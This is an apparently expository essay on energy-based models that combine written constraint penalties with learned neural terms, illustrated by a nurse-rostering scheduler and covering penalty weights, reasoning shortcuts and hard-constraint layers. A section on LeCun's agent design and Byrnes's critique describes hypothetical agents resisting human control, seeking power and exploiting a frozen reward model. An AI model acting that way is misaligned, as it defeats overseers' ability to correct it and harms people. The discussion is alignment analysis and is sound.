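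Convex problems are easier. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives conditions under which the penalised and constrained minima coincide. The objective and the inequality constraints must be convex, any equality constraints must be linear, some answer must satisfy the inequalities with room to spare, and the penalty weight must be large enough compared with the Lagrange multipliers. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the constraint is relaxed. Extending the hospital's legal limit by 0.1 hours would lower the best residual by 0.1, so the multiplier is 1, which is again the critical weight.

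### Why a neural residual is hard to bound

A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant. If the answers are continuous and the violation measure grows steadily with distance from the allowed set, some linear penalty weight is large enough to stop the learned term from outvoting the constraint, but that weight is difficult to find.

One method bounds the constant by multiplying the largest amounts by which each layer can stretch a difference in its input. Ten layers that can each triple a difference give a bound of $3^{10}=59{,}049$. The true constant may be far smaller, because a layer may never produce the input that the next layer stretches most. A penalty weight of 59,049 would be safe but would bring back the problem of the 60 uncovered slots in a much worse form.

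Testing, by contrast, can underestimate the weight a constraint needs. If an engineer measures the residual on a million rosters, the largest slope or difference among them is only a lower bound, so a weight based on it may be too small for the rest. Random rosters are also a poor sample, because minimisation searches for rosters on which the residual is unusually low. A better test is to minimise the energy over many different weeks and look for violations, although this can't prove that none exist. Any bound also has to be calculated again when the hospital retrains the network.

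Designers can avoid the estimate by limiting the network's output in advance or by enforcing the constraints outside the energy, as Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou do with an exact solver.

### Drawing answers at random

The critical weight applies to a model that returns the lowest-energy answer. Many energy-based models instead draw an answer at random from the Gibbs distribution, so no finite weight completely rules out a violation. With a rest weight of 4, roster C has the lowest energy, but at a temperature of 1 it comes up in only 51% of draws, and the two violating rosters make up the other 49%. At a temperature of 0.1, C comes up in more than 99% of draws.

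Ma and colleagues measured this effect in their readable model, which has no separate neural residual. They drew samples in 64 dimensions with a penalty for violating an energy-conservation constraint. Violations shrank as the penalty weight rose and as the temperature fell. With a weight of about 25 and a temperature of 0.01, the samples satisfied the constraint to within 0.01. Reports of a sampling model's penalty weight should therefore include the temperature.

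### Weights learned from data

So far a person has chosen the weights. Training can choose them instead, and then they reflect how often the records break the rule.

Li and Liu (2025), in *Incorporating Inductive Biases to Energy-based Generative Models*, study a model that is very close to a hybrid energy function. It adds a neural term to a hand-written statistic, such as a measure of violation, and training fits both the network and the statistic's weight. If the energy is $wv+R$, the average log-probability of the records changes with the weight at the rate

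$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[v]-\bar v_{\text{data}},$$

where the first quantity is the model's average violation and the second is the average in the records. Training raises the weight as long as the model breaks the rule more than the records do, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the averages are equal. This is Li and Liu's theorem, which they prove for any fixed network.

The table shows it applied to the three rosters, with the residual and coverage weight fixed at their original values. Only roster B is short of rest, so its share of the recorded weeks equals the average number of missing hours.

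| Share of recorded weeks with B | Fitted rest weight | Lowest-energy roster |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −1.4 | B |
| 96% | 0 | B |
| 77% | 2.0 | B |
| 10% | 5.4 | C |
| 1% | 7.8 | C |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | C |
| 0% | no finite value | C |

If the old schedulers broke the rule in 77% of weeks, the fitted weight makes the model break it in 77% of its draws. The hospital's written rule then describes past practice. In the first row, the records contain B so often that training rewards lost rest. In the last row, no recorded roster breaks the rule, so raising the weight always makes the records more probable, and the best value is infinite. Real training would stop at a finite weight.

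The theorem applies to random draws. A scheduler that always returns the lowest-energy roster picks B whenever the weight is below 3.5, so a 77% chance becomes 100% and a 10% chance becomes zero. The theorem also concerns an average over all cases. If the old records show shortened rest only during emergencies, the model's rosters could match that average while shortening rest in ordinary weeks.

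A fitted weight is even less informative when an unrestricted network is trained at the same time, because the network can cancel the hand-written term, making the averages equal at any weight, including zero.

Li and Liu's molecule experiment tests a rule that every molecule in the data satisfies. They used QM9, a collection of 133,885 small molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms each. Each atom can form only a limited number of bonds, and their statistic adds up the bonds beyond that limit, so it is zero throughout the dataset. They added this statistic to two existing neural models, EDP-GNN and GDSS, and evaluated validity on 10,000 generated molecules.

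| Model | Valid molecules | Average excess over the data |
|---|---|---|
| EDP-GNN | 88.33% | 1.85 |
| EDP-GNN with the bond rule | 94.52% | 0.98 |
| GDSS | 95.72% | 0.94 |
| GDSS with the bond rule | 96.73% | 0.93 |

The rule more than halved the share of EDP-GNN's molecules that were invalid. GDSS had less room to improve, and its average excess hardly changed. Its improvement of 1 percentage point is more than random sampling could explain (about half a point), but it might still be within the variation between training runs.

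With finite energies, every invalid molecule keeps some probability, so neither model could reach an average of zero. Li and Liu also trained with score matching, which takes less computation than maximum likelihood but only approximates it.

However, the two columns are hard to reconcile. If only invalid molecules had excess bonds, an average of 0.98 would mean about 18 excess bonds in each invalid molecule from the improved EDP-GNN, which is implausible for nine atoms. Perhaps Li and Liu computed the statistic at a different stage from the validity check. The validity figures are safer evidence, and they show that an explicit term with a learned weight can reduce violations without eliminating them.

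### What a weight of zero means

In the table of fitted weights, the weight is zero when B makes up 96% of the records, because the model already picks B that often without a rest penalty. Similarly, if everybody in the records follows a rule and the model always follows it even without a penalty, the averages already agree, so training leaves the weight at zero.

*Learning Soft Linear Constraints with Application to Citation Field Extraction* reports many penalties of zero. The 2014 system labels the parts of a bibliographic reference, such as author, title and journal, with a linear sequence model and soft constraints. Training raises a constraint's penalty when the correct labelling satisfies the constraint and the prediction doesn't, and lowers it in the reverse case, but never below zero.

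About a third of the 628 constraints ended with a penalty of zero. This can happen because the correct labellings don't obey the constraint, because the sequence model already satisfies it unaided, or because the penalties on other constraints enforce it as a side effect. Only the first reason suggests a bad constraint. A reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the system disregards a constraint or follows it without needing a penalty for it.

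An auditor can tell them apart by removing the penalty and counting violations. If there are none, the learned term satisfies the rule by itself on the cases tested. That may change with new data, so a designer who cares about the rule has a reason to keep the penalty's weight positive even when training would set it to zero.

The 2014 system learned its penalties on references that the sequence model hadn't trained on. The model had overfitted to its training references and already satisfied most constraints on them, so penalties learned from those references would have been too small.

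The learned penalties also allowed useful exceptions. In one reference, the correct labelling broke a constraint that a title and a language note shouldn't appear together. The system still returned that labelling because it violated only a soft constraint. Across the test set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.44 without these constraints, 95.39 with soft constraints and 94.60 when all of them were hard.

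Without the penalties, the model broke at least one constraint in about 24% of the test references. Adding the penalties removed every violation in about half of these. Not all of the remaining violations are overrides, since some of the automatically generated constraints contradict each other and a labelling that satisfies them all may not exist. The search found the true optimum for every test reference, so the remaining violations came from the scores and penalties, not from search errors.

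### When the search stops too early

Most hybrid energy functions don't offer that certainty. If the search stops before it reaches the minimum, the model can return an answer that violates a constraint even though a compliant answer has lower energy. The incomplete search causes this violation, although it looks as if the learned term outweighed the constraint.

In another version of the overrunning shift example, the residual is zero except for a V-shaped dip between one and three hours of overrun. The dip reaches −4 at two hours, perhaps because past managers often extended shifts by that much. With a linear penalty of 3 per hour, a two-hour overrun has energy $6-4=2$. A shift that ends on time has energy 0, so the global minimum satisfies the rule, and the critical weight is only 2.

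Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the answer a small step downhill, can still get stuck. At an overrun of one and a half hours, the penalty rises at 3 per hour of overrun and the residual falls at 4, so descent makes the shift longer. At two and a half hours both rise, so descent makes it shorter. Descent that starts above one hour therefore ends near two hours, and only descent that starts below one hour reaches the limit.

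A weight above 4 removes the trap, because the penalty is then steeper than the dip. The threshold for this energy is therefore 2 for exact minimisation and 4 for descent. Dolgopolik proves more generally that if the violation can always fall at a rate of at least $a$, and the weight is above $L/a$, descent cannot stop at a point that violates the constraints. He calls this result rather restrictive. For ordinary smooth constraints, he uses a 1979 theorem by Han and Mangasarian to show that the violation falls steadily near a violating point, but only where the constraints meet a standard regularity condition.

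That condition can fail when there are several rules, because fixing one violation may cause another. Suppose the rest weight is 4, so that A, B and C have energies of 5, 4.5 and 4, and the software improves a roster by changing one shift at a time. If the only route from B to C passes through A, the search stops at B. Raising the rest weight above 4.5 would let the search continue, since B would then be worse than A. Raising the coverage weight would increase A's energy and therefore the barrier between B and C.

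*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) describes an early example of this trade-off. Hopfield and Tank encoded the travelling-salesperson problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities, as an energy for a network to minimise. They wrote every term by hand, so there was no learned residual. Some terms penalised invalid tours, such as those with two cities in the same position, and another rewarded short distances. If the penalties were too weak, the network settled on invalid tours, and if they were too strong, the energy became stiff and hard to explore.

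A large weight on a squared penalty makes the optimization stiff. Gradient descent on $wy^2$ becomes unstable if the step size exceeds $1/w$, so a weight of 1,000 requires steps below 0.001. A residual with a slope of 1 then moves the answer by less than 0.001 per step, so crossing one unit takes more than a thousand steps. Increasing a weight to prevent overrides may therefore make the search worse.

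Learned constraint terms can have the same problem. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) considers puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A network learns an energy term for one local constraint, and the model adds up many copies of this term. With more copies, the model can handle larger puzzles without retraining, but the sum can become harder to minimise.

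These accounts explain the mechanism but don't measure how often a failed search produces violations in a model with written penalties and a neural residual. Anyone running such a model can measure this by searching again with the constraints made hard and comparing the energies of the two answers. If the compliant answer has higher energy, the learned term may have truly overridden the constraint, and a larger weight can prevent that. If it has lower energy, as C does at a rest weight of 4, the first search failed, and more starting points or a better search method should come before any change to the rule.

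## Can the learned part satisfy every constraint and still defeat its purpose?

A larger penalty weight can stop an override only if the energy function records the violation. So far, ordinary code has counted the missing hours of rest from the roster itself. Suppose the hospital instead uses a network to estimate how much rest each nurse will get, because some nurses are on call between shifts. Roster B is still one hour short, but the network estimates that it complies. B's explicit terms fall from 2 to 0, which lowers its energy from 2.5 to 0.5. It now beats C by 3.5 instead of 1.5, and the log shows no violation.

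This is a bypass, and no weight can fix it, because any weight times a recorded violation of zero is zero. A hard constraint would also accept B. The measures from earlier sections don't detect the problem either. B's margin over C splits into 0 for the rules and +3.5 for the residual, which looks like an ordinary preference between two compliant rosters, and the override count doesn't change.

If the network records only a fraction $f$ of B's missing hour, the critical weight rises from 3.5 to $3.5/f$. It is 7 if the network records half an hour and 35 if it records six minutes.

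Even a low error rate can cause this. If 100,000 possible rosters break the rest rule and the network wrongly passes 1% of them, the scheduler treats 1,000 non-compliant rosters as compliant. If short rest makes a roster easier to staff, the residual may well be lowest for one of those 1,000.

### Where the network enters the rule

Dickens and colleagues sort neural-symbolic energy models by what the network supplies to the hand-written part. Each design allows a different bypass.

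In a *deep symbolic variables* model, the network predicts the value of a variable in the rules, and inference treats that value as fixed. The written part therefore can't correct the network's mistakes, and designers rely on training to make the predictions obey the rules. The rest estimator works this way, so its errors enter the penalty uncorrected.

In a *deep symbolic parameters* model, the network's prediction is a starting point that inference can change, but changing it adds a penalty. Dickens and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle with handwritten digits. If the network reads a smudged 3 as an 8 and the row already contains an 8, inference can change the reading to 3. They recommend this design when the rules should correct weak predictions.

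That correction is sound because a valid Sudoku solution really does obey the rules, but a real roster may not. Suppose inference can also change the estimated hours of rest, $r$. The network correctly estimates 10 hours for B, and moving away from its estimate costs 1 per hour, so the relevant part of the energy is

$$|r-10|+2\max\{11-r,0\}.$$

This is 2 at $r=10$ and 1 at $r=11$, so inference changes the estimate but not the roster. B's total becomes 1.5, with no recorded violation, and raising the rest weight can't increase it further. A designer can prevent this by letting inference change the shifts but not the estimated facts about them, although the network's own errors remain.

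In a *deep symbolic potentials* model, the network selects or writes the rule. For example, a language model turns a word problem into a program that a solver runs. If a hospital translated its staffing policy this way and the program left out on-call hours, the solver's output could satisfy the program exactly and still break the policy. This bypass is easier to find than the others because a person can compare the program with the policy.

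An additive energy function avoids all three problems if ordinary code computes every violation from the answer itself. Code can do this for a rule about the hours between two shifts, but it's much harder for a rule about whether a nurse on call got any sleep.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers have studied wrongly learned variables most closely in neuro-symbolic predictors. These are classifiers, and most have no additive residual. A network extracts named concepts from an input such as a photograph, and hand-written rules connect the concepts to a label. The training data usually include the correct labels but not the correct concepts.

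*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with a task in which the label equals the sum of two digits. There are two training examples, images of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the label 5.

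The network should learn to read each digit correctly, but it could instead read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It would then add 4 and 5 as $3+6=9$, and 3 and 2 as $1+4=5$. Both sums match their labels and satisfy the rule, even though all four digits are wrong. The mistake shows up only on a new combination, such as 2 and 4, where the model answers $4+3=7$ instead of 6.

To count the shortcuts, let $g$ be the true concepts in a training example, $\alpha$ a map from true concepts to learned ones, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. The number of shortcuts is

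$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf 1[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\text{ for every training }g]-1.$$

The sum counts every map that gets all the labels right, and the final $-1$ removes the correct one. In the two examples, ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 maps, of which 59 are shortcuts. The table shows how extra information changes the count, assuming the network reads each digit separately and reads the same digit the same way every time.

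| Training information | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| $4+5=9$ and $3+2=5$ | 60 | 59 |
| The same, plus whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The same two sums, plus $5+5=10$ | 6 | 5 |
| The same two sums, plus both products | 4 | 3 |
| The same two sums, plus $5+5=10$ and $5+3=8$ | 1 | 0 |

In these two examples, the sums and products together allow maps other than the intended one, contrary to the overview. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 2 and 3 works the same way. Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, so adding the second task doesn't rule out the swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the constraints.

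More data won't always help. If the label is the parity of three yes-or-no concepts, each label fits four combinations, so the concepts are again not identifiable, even from a training set with every combination.

Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts don't matter to users who only need accurate labels on familiar data, but they do matter when the rules change. In their driving example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop correctly. If an ambulance then uses the same network with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Being able to add a rule without retraining was one of the main attractions of separate constraints, and a shortcut makes this unsafe.

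For a scheduler, the harm can be immediate, because the scheduler uses the rest estimate to decide whether a roster is acceptable and nobody checks that estimate against a correct answer. In the driving example, training does check the final action this way.

### How often do networks learn them?

Marconato and colleagues compared three models in their 2023 experiments. DeepProbLog applies probabilistic logic whenever it makes a prediction. The Semantic Loss penalises rule-breaking only during training. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

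In one test, the training set contained every combination of two handwritten digits, and for each model the researchers kept 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. The network had learned a shortcut in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss runs and all of the Logic Tensor Network runs. All three rates fell to zero when the network had to process each digit separately.

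Separate processing was not enough when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A network can then swap even and odd digits, for example by reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, which also add to 12. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the sums and the individual digits. The three remedies were direct supervision of concepts, a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image, and a term that encourages the network to use all the digits.

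| Model | Sums | Digits | Sums, three remedies | Digits, three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without the remedies, the models read the digits far less accurately than random guessing, because they had learned a consistent but wrong code. No single remedy solved the problem for any of the models. With all three remedies, the Semantic Loss model still scored more than 99% on sums but less than 50% on digits. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the separate neural layer this model uses to predict labels gives it extra freedom.

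The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that its predictions obey the written rules, such as never choosing both to stop and to move forward. Its F1 score was 71.4% for actions but 39.4% for concepts. Supervising the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Some low concept scores may be due to difficult images or poor annotations rather than shortcuts, since the annotations for left turns were unreliable. Still, a model can be guaranteed to obey a rule and yet be poor at recognizing the things the rule is about.

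Most of these results come from rules inside classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to additive energy functions, but the mechanism applies more widely. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that replacing exact logic with a softer version usually preserves the existing optima, including the unintended ones, and that networks trained with a consistency penalty have the same problem. The risk remains as long as nothing in the training loss depends on whether the concepts are right.

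### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. A hospital could measure how much nurses rest and train the estimator on those records. But an expressive network may get the labelled combinations right and others wrong, so ruling out every shortcut could require labels for every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are over two million combinations. Marconato and colleagues mention that a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, could supply labels more cheaply, but its mistakes would add noise to the training data.

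Prototypes need fewer labels. The designer provides a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new input by its similarity to them. This works if examples of the same concept form a distinct group in the network's internal representation, which they may not do for a concept like "adequate rest".

Editing the rules requires no labels, but someone has to find the ambiguity. In the driving case, a rule that red and green lights cannot occur together can help the model tell pedestrians from red lights, if some training scenes show a pedestrian and a green light together. But editing the rule for addition would change what addition means. Training on several tasks requires labels for each task, and the table of digit maps shows that a badly chosen second task leaves shortcuts in place.

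A reconstruction penalty makes the network keep enough information to redraw the image. This prevents it from merging two digits but not from swapping them. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit. Processing objects separately is easy when the input is already divided into objects, as with digits, but a street scene first needs another system to find them. Even then, separate processing doesn't always prevent these errors. If the label is the parity of two bits, a network that reads each bit separately can swap 0 and 1 and still get every answer right.

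The overview lists ten strategies for preventing shortcuts, including some that use no extra labels. Four of them had been tested on BDD-OIA, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts there.

Designers can also estimate the risk before training. The rsbench benchmark, which Bortolotti and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a tool called countrss that turns the counting formula into a logic problem and estimates the number of solutions. It assumes that the network handles concepts separately, because the problem would otherwise be too large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives a procedure for checking whether the rules allow any map other than the intended one. Both methods need a formal description of the concepts and rules, and they can't show which map a particular trained network has learned.

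If some shortcuts remain, the model can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several concept extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving example, they would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so users would know which concepts to distrust. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough in practice. But agreement doesn't prove that a concept is right, because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

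### Rules that never apply

An if-then rule is easier to satisfy while defeating its purpose. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. The rule then holds whether or not Q is true, so the model may never learn to recognise Q. This is a particular problem when labels are scarce and the rules provide most of the training signal.

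Suppose a hospital requires 11 hours of rest after a night shift, and a network decides which shifts count as nights. Let $P$ be the network's degree of belief that a shift is a night shift, and $Q$ the degree to which enough rest follows. A hinge penalty for breaking the rule is

$$w\max\{P-Q,0\}.$$

If $P=0.9$ and $Q=0.2$, the penalty is $0.7w$. Either raising $Q$ or lowering $P$ by 0.7 removes it. When the recorded rest is short and fixed, training can only reduce this penalty by lowering $P$, so the network learns to classify fewer shifts as nights. A larger $w$ strengthens this effect.

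The same thing can happen after training, when the network is fixed. The scheduler can search for night shifts that the network classifies as day shifts, perhaps because they start slightly earlier than the night shifts in its training data. The nurses still work through the night, but no rest rule applies to them.

If a rule never applies, the ward may have no night shifts, or the network may be bypassing the rule. To tell which, the hospital needs a count of night shifts that doesn't come from the network. It could also define night shifts by the clock, which would prevent this bypass but might miss shifts that are just as tiring.

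### Harms that no rule mentions

A scheduler can also record every variable correctly and still defeat the purpose of its rules. Let D be a roster in which one nurse works twelve days in a row, with 11 hours of rest after every shift. It fills every slot and breaks no written rule. If its residual is 1, it beats C by 3, entirely because of the residual. Increasing the penalty weights doesn't change that margin because both rosters have zero violations.

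If the hospital wrote the rest rule to prevent exhaustion, D defeats that purpose. The hospital can add a limit on consecutive shifts after it notices D, but the scheduler will then choose among the rosters the updated rules allow. If past managers often overworked one person, the residual may have learned to prefer this kind of roster.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in additive hybrids. It is also hard to define, because D's energy looks the same as that of a harmless compliant roster to which the residual assigns low energy, and only someone who knows the rule's purpose can tell the two rosters apart.

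### LeCun's fixed cost

The same difficulty is central to a dispute about a proposed AI agent. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, who also led the tutorial on energy-based learning, sketched an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. For a state of the world $s$, the cost is

$$C(s)=\mathrm{IC}(s)+\mathrm{TC}(s).$$

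The intrinsic cost, $\mathrm{IC}$, measures immediate discomfort, such as a low battery or a dangerous temperature. It is hard-wired, so training can't change it. The trainable critic, $\mathrm{TC}$, predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. A learned world model supplies the predicted states.

LeCun argues that whoever designs the intrinsic cost determines how the agent behaves. He proposes including social drives in it, such as finding human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, and keeping it fixed so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. This design also has an advantage over the scheduler, whose residual can learn a negative copy of the rules from past rosters. The critic is trained to forecast the fixed cost, so accurate training does not push it to cancel that cost. If the designers double the cost and the agent's behaviour stays the same, an accurate critic's predictions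 double too.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a fixed cost is useful only if someone knows what to put in it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he starts with three of the proposed drives: hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid a flat battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control. He argues that removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and many other goals would also give the agent reasons to seek power.

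The social drives pose a different problem, because no line of code measures human joy. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost. This part of the cost would be fixed, but not an explicit term in the sense used here, since nobody could read it.

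Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin so that they constantly praise it. This scene could get the best possible rating on all five questions. He uses it to illustrate how the ratings can go wrong, not as a forecast. It combines two of the bypasses above, since the learned score may be wrong about a scene unlike any in its training data, and none of the five questions covers whether the people consented.

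A frozen network still makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and an agent that searches for low-energy states will tend to find those mistakes. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until odd textures produce an extreme score. The critic may also misjudge the future energy of an unusual plan. Byrnes considers penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he expects the obvious versions of this penalty to prevent the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

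The best defence of LeCun is that a position paper needn't contain finished code, and that human brains show innate drives can produce kindness. Byrnes accepts that the human case is some evidence that a solution exists. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. But he says nobody knows what those lines are, and researchers should work them out before building the rest of the agent. When a commenter suggested using people's informed, unmanipulated judgement of an outcome before it happens, Byrnes agreed that it was easy to improve on the original proposal, but denied that anyone had a version that gave strong reason to expect a safe agent.

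Neither side has experimental evidence, because the design they are arguing about is only a sketch. Byrnes has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether keeping a cost fixed makes it correct. His broader claim, that an agent built on the paper's suggestions would almost certainly want to kill people, depends on his guesses about how the agent would work and how capable it would be.

### Can a fixed cost read a changing representation?

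One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take as input the world model's latent variables, the numbers the model uses to represent a situation, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the learned score more reliable on new scenes but could make labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of those facts the latent variables represent, and people can't easily tell.

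He also asked how a fixed module could work if its inputs kept changing meaning. The world model continues to learn, and its training doesn't have to preserve what each number means. Suppose a fixed rule in the scheduler requires a latent variable to be at least 11, and the variable records hours of rest. After an update, the model records rest in half-hours instead. It has lost no information and predicts equally well, but ten hours of rest now appears as 20 and passes the rule, even though the rule and its weight haven't changed.

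Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the internal representation into text people can understand. The commenter also argued that immutability is a matter of degree. The world model could learn slowly enough for the translators, the critic and human overseers to keep up, perhaps with its higher levels changing little over any five years.

This is a reasonable way to handle sudden changes, but it gives up much of the benefit of an agent that keeps learning. The translator also has the same problem as the rest estimator. It is a learned model that supplies the variables for a fixed rule, so if it reports 11 hours when the truth is 10, the rule applies no penalty. People would have to keep checking its translations against facts from another source.

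For some costs, a direct measurement can provide that check. The meaning of a battery gauge or force sensor reading doesn't change when the world model learns, although the agent still needs the model to predict future readings. Hunger and pain are the easiest drives to measure this way, but Byrnes thinks they are among those that would give the agent a reason to resist human control. The drives meant to make the agent kind depend on judging what people feel, which no gauge measures.

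## Can a model be built so that the learned part cannot outvote a constraint?

A model can be built this way as long as ordinary code can check the constraint. The strictest designs remove every violating answer before comparing energies, so the learned residual can't cause one to be chosen. Looser designs keep the violating answers but limit how much the residual can lower their energy. A large enough penalty weight also prevents the residual from overriding the constraint, but such a weight is hard to find and can distort the trade-offs between rules.

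### Searching only the permitted answers

With three rosters, the scheduler can apply a hard constraint by deleting A and B, which violate it, and returning C. With $10^{20}$ rosters, nobody can list and delete the violating ones, so the search itself has to enforce the constraint. Integer programming solvers do this for yes-or-no decisions under linear inequalities, but they can't directly minimise a neural network, because it isn't linear.

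Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou get around this by rewriting the network as linear inequalities. Most of their system, EnerGNN, is a large network that reads the problem once, before the search starts, so its outputs are constants during the search. Only a small second network depends on the answer, and it has a single layer of 32 ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $a$ of its inputs and outputs $h=\max\{0,a\}$. The sum is already linear. To express the maximum, suppose that $a$ always lies between a lower bound $\ell\le 0$ and an upper bound $u\ge 0$. The solver gets one extra yes-or-no variable $z$ and four inequalities:

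$$h\ge a,\qquad h\ge 0,\qquad h\le a-\ell(1-z),\qquad h\le uz.$$

If $z=0$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h$ to be 0, and the first then requires $a\le 0$. If $z=1$, the first and third force $h$ to equal $a$, and the second requires $a\ge 0$. In both cases $h=\max\{0,a\}$, so the solver minimises the network's exact output.

For example, let $y_1$ be 1 if the first of two trainees works on Friday night, and $y_2$ be 1 if the second does. A ReLU unit with input $a=y_1+y_2-1$, which has bounds of −1 and 1, outputs 1 only if both trainees work. Separate scores for each trainee can't express this. When Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou replaced the ReLU layer with a linear one in a knapsack problem whose items affect each other's value, the average gap from the best solution rose from 0.31% to 26.87%.

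The bounds come from tracing the smallest and largest possible inputs through the network. Loose bounds slow the solver down but don't change its answer, whereas an unnecessarily large penalty weight can change it. The solver minimises the energy subject to these inequalities and the hard constraints. If it finishes, it returns the permitted answer with the lowest learned energy. If it stops early, any answer it has found is still permitted.

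Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou tested the method on 100 problems of each of three types. Every answer satisfied the encoded constraints, as the construction guarantees. The table compares the method's average times with those of an exact solver on the original problem.

| Problem | Original problem | EnerGNN | Gap from the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 525 s | 3.56 s | 0.31% |
| Cell therapy supply chain | 3,729 s | 214 s | 0.05% |
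| Auctions | 0.14 s | 8.62 s | 0.53% |

EnerGNN was much faster on the first two problems but about 60 times slower on the auctions, which have a linear objective that the ordinary solver handles easily. These times exclude generating training examples and training the network, which took almost 127 hours for the supply chain. The faster searches would recover that time after about 130 problems. The part of the network inside the solver must stay small, because using two layers of 64 units raised the knapsack time to 186 seconds without improving the solutions.

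Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou also added constraints without retraining the network. In 1,092 supply chain tests, they closed one, two or three of the facilities used in the best plan. EnerGNN's new plans were all feasible, and their average gap rose only from 0.21% with one closure to 0.45% with three. Neural Diving, which uses a network's predictions to fix some decisions before the solver starts, found a feasible plan in only 49% of the three-closure cases. But feasibility doesn't guarantee a good plan. When the new constraints forced two particular facilities open and two others closed, EnerGNN's average gap was 4.83%.

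### Zero probability for violations

A model that draws its answers at random needs a different construction, because any finite penalty leaves violating answers some probability. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a classifier with

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)},$$

where $q$ is a learned distribution and $c$ is 1 if the answer satisfies the constraints and 0 otherwise. If $-\log q$ is the learned energy, this is the Gibbs distribution with an infinite penalty weight. In the roster example, the residual alone gives C a probability of 2%. With both rules hard, that rises to 100%.

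One of their tasks is to predict the path with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft. A classifier that was penalized for broken paths only during training still produced some. The new layer gives every broken path a probability of zero.

$Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every permitted answer, and a hundred yes-or-no labels have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Ahmed and colleagues write $q$ and $c$ as circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications. Circuits save steps by factoring sums, for example by computing $(a+b)(c+d)$ instead of $ac+ad+bc+bd$. If the circuits have the right structure, one pass through the combined circuit gives $Z$, in time proportional to that circuit's size.

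A complicated set of rules may produce an enormous circuit. The learned part also has to be a circuit. A network can set that circuit's parameters for each input, but the circuit can't be an arbitrary function of the answer, as the residual in an additive energy can. Ahmed and colleagues rate the energy-based models in their comparison as expressive but neither efficient nor certain to obey the constraints, so their layer gains efficiency and certainty by restricting the learned part.

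*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to continuous answers, such as a pedestrian's future position. The permitted region can be any combination of linear inequalities, such as the ground around several buildings, and the probability density outside it is zero. $Z$ is now an integral. Computing it exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem.

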